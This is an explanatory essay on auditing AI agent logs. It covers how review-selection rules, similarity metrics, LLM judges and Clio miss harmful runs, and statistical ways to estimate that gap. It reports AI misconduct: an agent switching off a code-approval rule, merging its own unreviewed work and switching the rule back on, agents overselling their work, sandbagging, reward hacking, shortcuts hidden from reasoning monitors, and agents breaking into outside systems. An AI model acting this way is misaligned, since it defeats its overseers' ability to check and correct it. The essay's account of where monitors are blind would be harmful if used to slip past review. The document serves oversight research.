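Keeping the rule secret mostly delays adaptation to it. Woodruff and Zhou show that a sketch made of r random rows can stay accurate for a number of questions proportional to r, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. They also describe an attack on such sketches that needs only about that many questions. In a review system, a suspended account or a follow-up question from staff could likewise reveal information about the rule.

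Adding noise to the published answers slows the leak. One approach uses techniques from *differential privacy*, a mathematical way of limiting how much a published result reveals about the data behind it. The software runs many copies of a sketch, each with its own random numbers, and publishes a noisy version of their median answer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it can then answer Q questions with about √Q copies instead of one per question, so 10,000 questions need about 100 copies.

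Woodruff and Zhou describe a similar method for hash-based nearest-neighbour search, which resembles the search for near-duplicates in a review system. Each copy of the search lists all the close matches it finds, and the software returns the match with the highest noisy count. The method needs more copies when an item has many close matches, so it could need a lot of computation for agent logs, where hundreds of runs may be nearly identical.

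Keeping the rule secret also prevents outside researchers from testing it, so accidental blind spots may last longer. And secrecy does not stop training from rewarding whatever reviewers miss, because this can happen even if the model knows nothing about the rule.

### What changing the metric buys

A review team can also replace its metric from time to time. *Sketch switching* does this with a proven guarantee. The software prepares several independent sketches and relies on one until its published estimate has to change noticeably, then retires that sketch and moves to the next. The number of sketches needed depends on how often the answer can change. A count that only grows from one to a million can double about 20 times, so tracking it to within roughly a factor of two takes a few dozen sketches at most.

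Changing the metric helps most when the old and new ones miss different kinds of runs. Suppose a kind of harmful run has no chance of review under one metric and a 2% chance under another. If the team uses each metric half the time, the average chance is 1%. If both metrics miss that kind of run, the chance stays at zero.

The guarantee for sketch switching relies on independent random numbers, which two embedding models trained on similar text do not provide. All nine configurations that Frias tested, for example, were much better at detecting shared words than reversed meanings. Each time the team changes the metric, it also has to test the new one and will find it harder to compare results from before and after.

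### Training on what reviewers find

Woodruff and Zhou stress that data can depend on earlier outputs without malice. For example, a recommendation system may change what its users watch and then learn from their choices. Training on reviewed logs can create a similar feedback loop.

Suppose a shortcut earns a model a reward g during training, and developers apply a penalty c whenever reviewers catch it. If the chance of being caught is q, the shortcut earns on average

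g − qc

Training discourages the shortcut only if qc is greater than g, where q is the chance that the shortcut is penalised, c is the penalty and g is the reward from the shortcut. If reviewers see a uniform sample of 100 runs out of 6,390, q is at most 1.6%, so the penalty must be more than about 64 times the reward. If the selection rule never picks runs with this shortcut, q is zero and no penalty is large enough to discourage it.

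Suppose there are two shortcuts, each with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10 when caught. Reviewers catch the conspicuous one 20% of the time, so it earns 1 − 2 = −1 on average. They catch the inconspicuous one 0.2% of the time, so it earns 0.98. If honest work earns 0, training makes the conspicuous shortcut rarer and the inconspicuous one more common. This can happen even if the model has no information about the reviewers, as long as it occasionally takes the inconspicuous shortcut for training to reinforce.

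If the inconspicuous shortcut earns no reward, training is unlikely to make it more common. Its share of the remaining misbehaviour still grows as the conspicuous shortcut disappears.

The reviewers' figures could make this look like progress. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 runs, each shortcut appears in 1,000 runs, and reviewers read 1,000 of the total. At the rates above, they catch about 202 cases. After training, the conspicuous shortcut appears in 100 runs and the inconspicuous one in 2,000. If the rates stay the same, reviewers now catch about 24 cases, a drop of 88%, although the true number of cases has risen from 2,000 to 2,100. A uniform random sample of 1,000 runs would contain about 20 cases before training and 21 after, so it would not falsely suggest an improvement.

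Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a comparable effect in a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is only an analogy for log review, because the penalty acted on what the model wrote rather than on which runs people read. In both cases, though, the pressure acts on the visible form of a behaviour and can leave a less visible form in place.

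The calculation also assumes that correcting one shortcut doesn't affect the other. If correcting the conspicuous shortcut also makes a model less likely to take the inconspicuous one, the inconspicuous one could decline even though reviewers rarely see it. Developers could check for this by setting aside a random sample of runs, leaving it out of training, and comparing its rate of misbehaviour over time with that of the runs their usual rule selects.

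## Audits of what a selection rule misses

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a system called Clio to look for patterns in far more conversations than its staff could read. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how the system works, how it was tested and what it can miss.

### Clio

For each conversation, a small language model writes a short summary that answers a question, such as what task the user asked for. Clio embeds the summaries as vectors, so the question controls which conversations end up close together. It groups the vectors with *k-means*, which places a chosen number of centres among them and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. A larger model reads some of the summaries in each cluster, titles the cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Analysts browse the titles instead of the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations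 costs about $49.

Clio can expose misuse that no single conversation reveals. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were acting together and removed them. A reviewer who saw one conversation without knowing the cluster's size would have seen a harmless request.

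Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand. They judged 93% of the summaries of random conversations accurate, and 98% of the summaries of conversations that safety software had flagged. The main errors were in summaries of long conversations on several topics, which sometimes left out some of the user's requests. The researchers also generated artificial conversations on known topics. Clio placed 94% of those on ordinary topics in the right broad category, and 84% of those on concerning topics such as illegal drug manufacture. Some of the concerning categories overlapped, and the model that wrote those conversations was often evasive, which may explain part of the gap.

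These tests provide little evidence about rare misuse, because each category contained about 1,000 conversations on average. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. In ordinary analyses, Clio also discards small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on those protections, gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 chats. Anthropic's safety staff work without this filter.

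Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. They had a Claude model score 500,000 randomly sampled conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning each one was. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, for example, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

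Cluster averages can expose a weakness that affects many conversations but not one that affects a single conversation. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, raising one score from 1 to 5 raises the average by 0.004. The comparison also cannot reveal misuse that both the classifiers and the scoring model miss.

### Models that read every log

A language model can judge every log without comparing it with other logs. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5 do this for about 8,600 real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the staff of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. The judge looked for *overselling*, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and *monitor evasion*, where an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against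 each verdict of "severe" and could overturn it.

| Sessions | Behaviour | Present | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule requiring someone else to approve changes to the main code, merged its own unreviewed work and switched the rule back on. Those few commands would barely change the averaged embedding of a long session, but a judge told to look for such behaviour can recognise them.

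The judge's instructions also create blind spots. This judge looked for two behaviours and would not have reported a leak of customer records that involved neither. Transluce found omissions harder to detect than actions, because showing that an agent never ran a required review means checking the whole log. The rubric required strong evidence for a severe verdict, so the judge could rate harm as minor if the log did not record it. Because GPT-5.6 Sol checked only the severe verdicts, it could remove false alarms but not recover missed cases. Judges that read one log at a time also miss harm spread over several, as Stein and colleagues found with split requests.

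Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured misses and false alarms on agent logs that people had already labelled for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best AI auditors caught nearly all the *reward hacking*, where an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, where an agent hides what it can do. The sandbagging figure is less certain to carry over to real cases because researchers typically produced the sandbagging logs by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning.

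In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, apparently a news report on the same study, reported 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor that catches 98% of cheating and has a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of runs involved cheating. The ratio gets much worse when harm is rarer. If 50 of 50,000 runs were harmful, the same auditor would catch 49 and raise about 2,500 false alarms, or about 51 for each real catch.

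A team that could read 500 runs would still have to choose among about 2,550 flagged ones. If it chose at random, it would reach about 10 of the 50 harmful runs, whereas a random sample of 500 from the whole pool would contain 0.5 on average. Machine review is a large improvement for harms that the auditor recognises. But if the team used a similarity metric to choose among the flagged runs, the metric could again hide some of the harmful ones.

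Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested were unsuitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If an auditor flags a share f of all runs, has a false-alarm rate a and catches a share c of misbehaviour, the true share of misbehaviour is

(f − a) / (c − a)

If 6% of runs are flagged, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 98%, the estimated true rate is about 1.1%. If the false-alarm rate on these logs were 5.5%, the estimate would be about half that. Teams therefore need to measure the error rates on logs like the ones they are auditing.

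AI auditors can also be misled by the logs they read. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that one of the models it relied on often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

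Outside evaluators can do such checks only if developers let them see the logs. METR published its approach to risk assessment in October 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the next day that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Under its approach, METR may disclose whether a developer has removed information from its report and whether the findings depended on that information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it. That assessment concerned the pace of AI research, not log review, but the same terms would let readers know that evidence was missing without letting them check it. Access would also be of limited use for finding blind spots if evaluators received only the logs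 that the developer's own rule had selected.

### Planted cases

Researchers have often tested AI oversight by planting problems and counting how many the overseers find. The other methods below come from legal review, medicine, ecology, codebreaking and survey statistics, and no one appears to have published a test of them on a rule that selects agent logs by similarity.

To test a selection rule, a team can copy a harmless run, change only the step that would make it harmful, and add the altered copy to the pool. *Recall* for a given kind of harm is then

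recall = planted runs selected / planted runs

A small test can mislead. If a rule selects 500 of 50,000 runs, uniform sampling would give each planted run a 1% chance of selection. A rule that selected none of 40 planted runs would prove little, since uniform sampling would also miss all 40 about two-thirds of the time. But the testers know which runs they planted, so software can check the results without anyone reading the runs, and can repeat the test 1,000 times with one planted run each time. Uniform sampling would then select about 10 of the planted runs, and the chance that it selected none would be about 1 in 23,000.

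The software should add one planted run at a time, because forty similar runs could form their own cluster and change what the rule selects. It should also vary the rest of the pool between tests, for example by using a random half of it each time. Otherwise, a rule such as farthest-point sampling from a fixed start would produce the same result whenever the same run was planted.

Teams should report recall separately for each kind of harm, because a selection rule can miss one kind entirely and still have a high average. *TRACE* (2026), a test set of cheating in code, covers 54 subcategories. If each had the same number of planted cases, a rule that selected every case in 53 subcategories and none in the last would have an average recall of 98%.

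An audit also needs harmless planted examples. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors to investigate models with hidden behaviours. Some auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings, and the researchers had to mix in models with nothing hidden to keep false alarms low. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) similarly counts false alarms on honest failures separately, because an agent that tried and failed can look like one that cheated. For a similarity metric, the equivalent control is a harmless edit of the same length as the harmful one. If the rule selects both equally often, the metric is responding to the size of the edit, not its harm.

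Selecting a harmful run is useful only if the reader recognises the problem. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), AI auditors at least partly identified 17 of 33 planted acts of sabotage, the same number as human auditors with their findings pooled. If a rule selects a kind of harm 2% of the time and readers recognise half the cases they see, the chance of detection is 1%.

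Planted cases cover only harms that somebody has thought of, and edited logs may lack the side effects of real misbehaviour, such as failed attempts or unusual explanations. Researchers can get more realistic logs by planting an opportunity to cheat and letting the agent decide whether to take it, though someone still has to think of the opportunity. If they design the task so that software can detect the cheating with certainty, they also avoid the errors of judging logs afterwards, an advantage that *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) discusses.

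### Random samples of unselected runs

Lawyers face a similar problem when software sorts millions of documents into those that might matter to a case and those that probably don't. In an *elusion test*, they read a random sample of the rejected documents. *Elusion* is the share of rejected documents that are in fact relevant:

elusion ≈ relevant documents in the sample / size of the sample

Suppose a metric-based rule selects 500 of 50,000 runs and reviewers find 20 harmful ones. They then read 300 random runs from the other 49,500 and find 3 more. The estimated elusion is only 1%, but that amounts to 495 harmful runs among the 49,500. The rule would have found only 20 of about 515, a recall of 4%. The estimate is rough because it rests on three finds. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 100 to 1,400 missed runs.

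The test can detect kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, if the reader recognises them. But the sample has to include runs that software removed as near-duplicates or incomplete.

When the random sample contains no harm at all, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on how much harm the pool could contain. It comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the earlier formula for the chance that n random draws all miss a behaviour, equal to 5%, which gives

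p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If reviewers find no harm in 300 random runs, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the pool is harmful.

| Random runs read, none harmful | 95% upper limit on the harmful share |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 reviews. The team needs somewhat fewer if it only wants to know about one pool of 50,000 runs, because reading a large part of the pool leaves fewer runs that could be harmful. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that pool would contain five harmful runs, and a random sample of about 22,500 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the pool contained only one harmful run, the team would have to read 47,500 to have the same chance of finding it.

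The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful run they read. If they recognise only 70%, the limit becomes 3/(0.7n), which is 1.4% for 300 runs. An AI auditor could read 30,000 runs, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, people would have to check about 1,500 false alarms.

Finding no harm in 300 runs that a similarity metric selected does not support the same conclusion, because the formula requires random draws.

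### Capture and recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. A review team could use two similarity metrics in place of the two catches. If reviewers find n₁ harmful runs with one metric and n₂ with the other, and m runs appear in both groups, the estimated total is

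N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose one metric leads reviewers to 20 harmful runs and the other to 15, with 5 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Reviewers have found 30 different harmful runs, so about 30 remain unfound. A common correction for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and m is the number of runs in both, gives 55 and still works when no run appears in both groups.

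The estimate assumes that the two metrics find runs independently of each other. That is doubtful for similarity metrics, since different embedding models can share a weakness, as they did in Frias's audit. Suppose a pool contains 200 harmful runs, of which 40 look unusual under both metrics and 160 look routine under both. If each metric independently leads reviewers to half of the 40 unusual runs, they find 20 with each metric, including 10 found with both. The estimate is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which leaves out all 160 runs in the shared blind spot.

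A random sample would be independent of any metric, but it would usually include too few of the harmful runs found with the metric to be useful. If reviewers using a metric have found 20 harmful runs in a pool of 50,000, a random sample of 300 would include only 0.12 of them on average. Capture-recapture is therefore better at showing that many harmful runs remain than at showing that few do. If the harmful runs found with two metrics overlap little, many more probably remain unfound, but a large overlap could mean either that reviewers have found nearly all of them or that both metrics miss the same kinds of runs.

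### Kinds of behaviour nobody has seen

*Good–Turing estimation* grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. It uses the kinds of item that appear exactly once in a random sample to estimate how much of the pool belongs to kinds that have not appeared at all:

share of the pool in unseen kinds ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds that appear once and n is the sample size. If reviewers sort 300 random runs by kind of behaviour and 12 kinds appear once, about 12/300, or 4%, of the pool belongs to kinds they have not seen.

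The formula works because the number of kinds seen exactly once can be used to estimate the chance that the next draw reveals a new kind. A kind that makes up a share p of the pool appears exactly once in n draws with probability n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves p · (1 − p)^(n−1), the chance that the kind is absent from n − 1 draws and appears in the next. Summing over all kinds gives the chance that this next draw reveals a new kind.

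A review team can use this estimate to judge whether reading more random runs is likely to turn up new behaviour, but not whether that behaviour will be harmful. The team could count only kinds of harm, but if it has found none, the estimate is zero, even though the upper bound on the harmful share after 300 reviews is still 1% by the rule of three.

The result also depends on how reviewers define a kind. If they put "copied the records to the archive" and "copied the records to a public website" in the same category, the leak never counts as a new kind. The formula fails for runs selected by farthest-point sampling, because that rule avoids repeats and a large share of the kinds would appear only once whatever the pool contained.

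### A minimum chance for every run

A team can combine random and targeted selection and still get an unbiased estimate of the total harm, as long as every run has some chance of review and the software records that chance. Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of run i, and let hᵢ be 1 if the run is harmful and 0 if it is not. *Inverse-probability weighting* estimates the number of harmful runs as

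H = sum of hᵢ / πᵢ over the reviewed runs

A harmful run with a 1% chance of review counts as 100 runs if it is selected and 0 if it is not, so it counts as 1 on average. If every harmful run has some chance of review and is weighted by the inverse of that chance, the average estimate equals the true total. A harmful run with no chance of review always counts as 0, which makes the estimate too low on average.

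Suppose an AI auditor flags 1,000 of 50,000 runs. The software gives each flagged run a 20.6% chance of review and each of the others a 0.6% chance, which adds up to 500 reviews on average. If reviewers find 10 harmful runs among the flagged ones and 1 among the rest, the estimate is

10/0.206 + 1/0.006 ≈ 49 + 167 = 216

The one harmful run found among the unflagged runs contributes more than three-quarters of the total. If the draw had missed it, the estimate would have been 49. The method is unbiased over many draws, but any one estimate can be far off when a harmful run has a very low chance of selection.

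Weighting also matters when a sampling method favours some items by accident. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled individual replies from Claude and included every conversation with at least one reply in the sample. If each reply has a 1% chance of being sampled, a conversation with one reply has a 1% chance of inclusion and one with 20 replies has an 18% chance. An unweighted count would overstate how common something is if it happens more in long conversations. For other analyses, they avoided this bias by sampling whole conversations.

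### Dividing 500 reviews among 50,000 trajectories

Suppose a team can read 500 of 50,000 trajectories. It uses a similarity metric to choose 200, then draws the other 300 at random from the remaining 49,800. Each of those 49,800 has a 0.6% chance of review, so each harmful trajectory in the random sample represents an estimated 49,800/300 = 166 harmful trajectories among them.

If reviewers find 8 harmful runs among the metric's picks and 2 in the random sample, the estimated total is

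8 + 2 × 166 = 340

or about 0.7% of the pool. Dividing all 10 finds by all 500 reviews would give 2%, or 1,000 harmful runs, because the metric picked runs that were more likely to be harmful. The estimate of 340 is still rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 to 1,200.

If reviewers find no harm in the random sample, there could still be nearly 500 harmful runs among the unread ones, according to the rule of three. The next table shows how the random share affects what the team can learn about harm the metric never selects.

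| Random places | Metric places | Chance of review for each run the metric leaves out | Upper limit on harm if the random sample has none | Chance of seeing a behaviour in 1% of runs | Chance of seeing a behaviour in 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | No limit | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.2% | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 200 | 0.6% | 1% | 95% | 26% |
| 500 | 0 | 1% | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |

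Increasing the number of random places from 300 to 500 raises the chance of seeing the rarer behaviour by 13 percentage points. The metric may be a better way to fill those 200 places, depending on how well it finds other kinds of harm, which the team can measure with planted cases. Suppose the tests show that the metric has a 40% chance of selecting at least one run from an isolated group of five harmful runs. The team would then have about a 42% chance of seeing that group with the split budget, compared with 5% if all 500 places are random. If the metric's chance is only 5%, the split offers little gain on isolated groups and makes hidden behaviour harder to find.

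Randomly chosen reviews become more useful when the team repeats the audit. If a behaviour that the metric never selects appears in 50 of every 50,000 runs, 300 random reviews a month have a 26% chance of including it in the first month and an 83% chance within six months. A harmful run that happens only once has a 0.6% chance of being reviewed that month, and later audits don't improve those odds because they sample new runs.

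Reviewing a small random share of runs may also discourage misbehaviour. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that rare audits can deter agents if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agents cannot learn in advance which runs people will check. If agents can erase the evidence, developers have to make misbehaviour less rewarding or harder to conceal.
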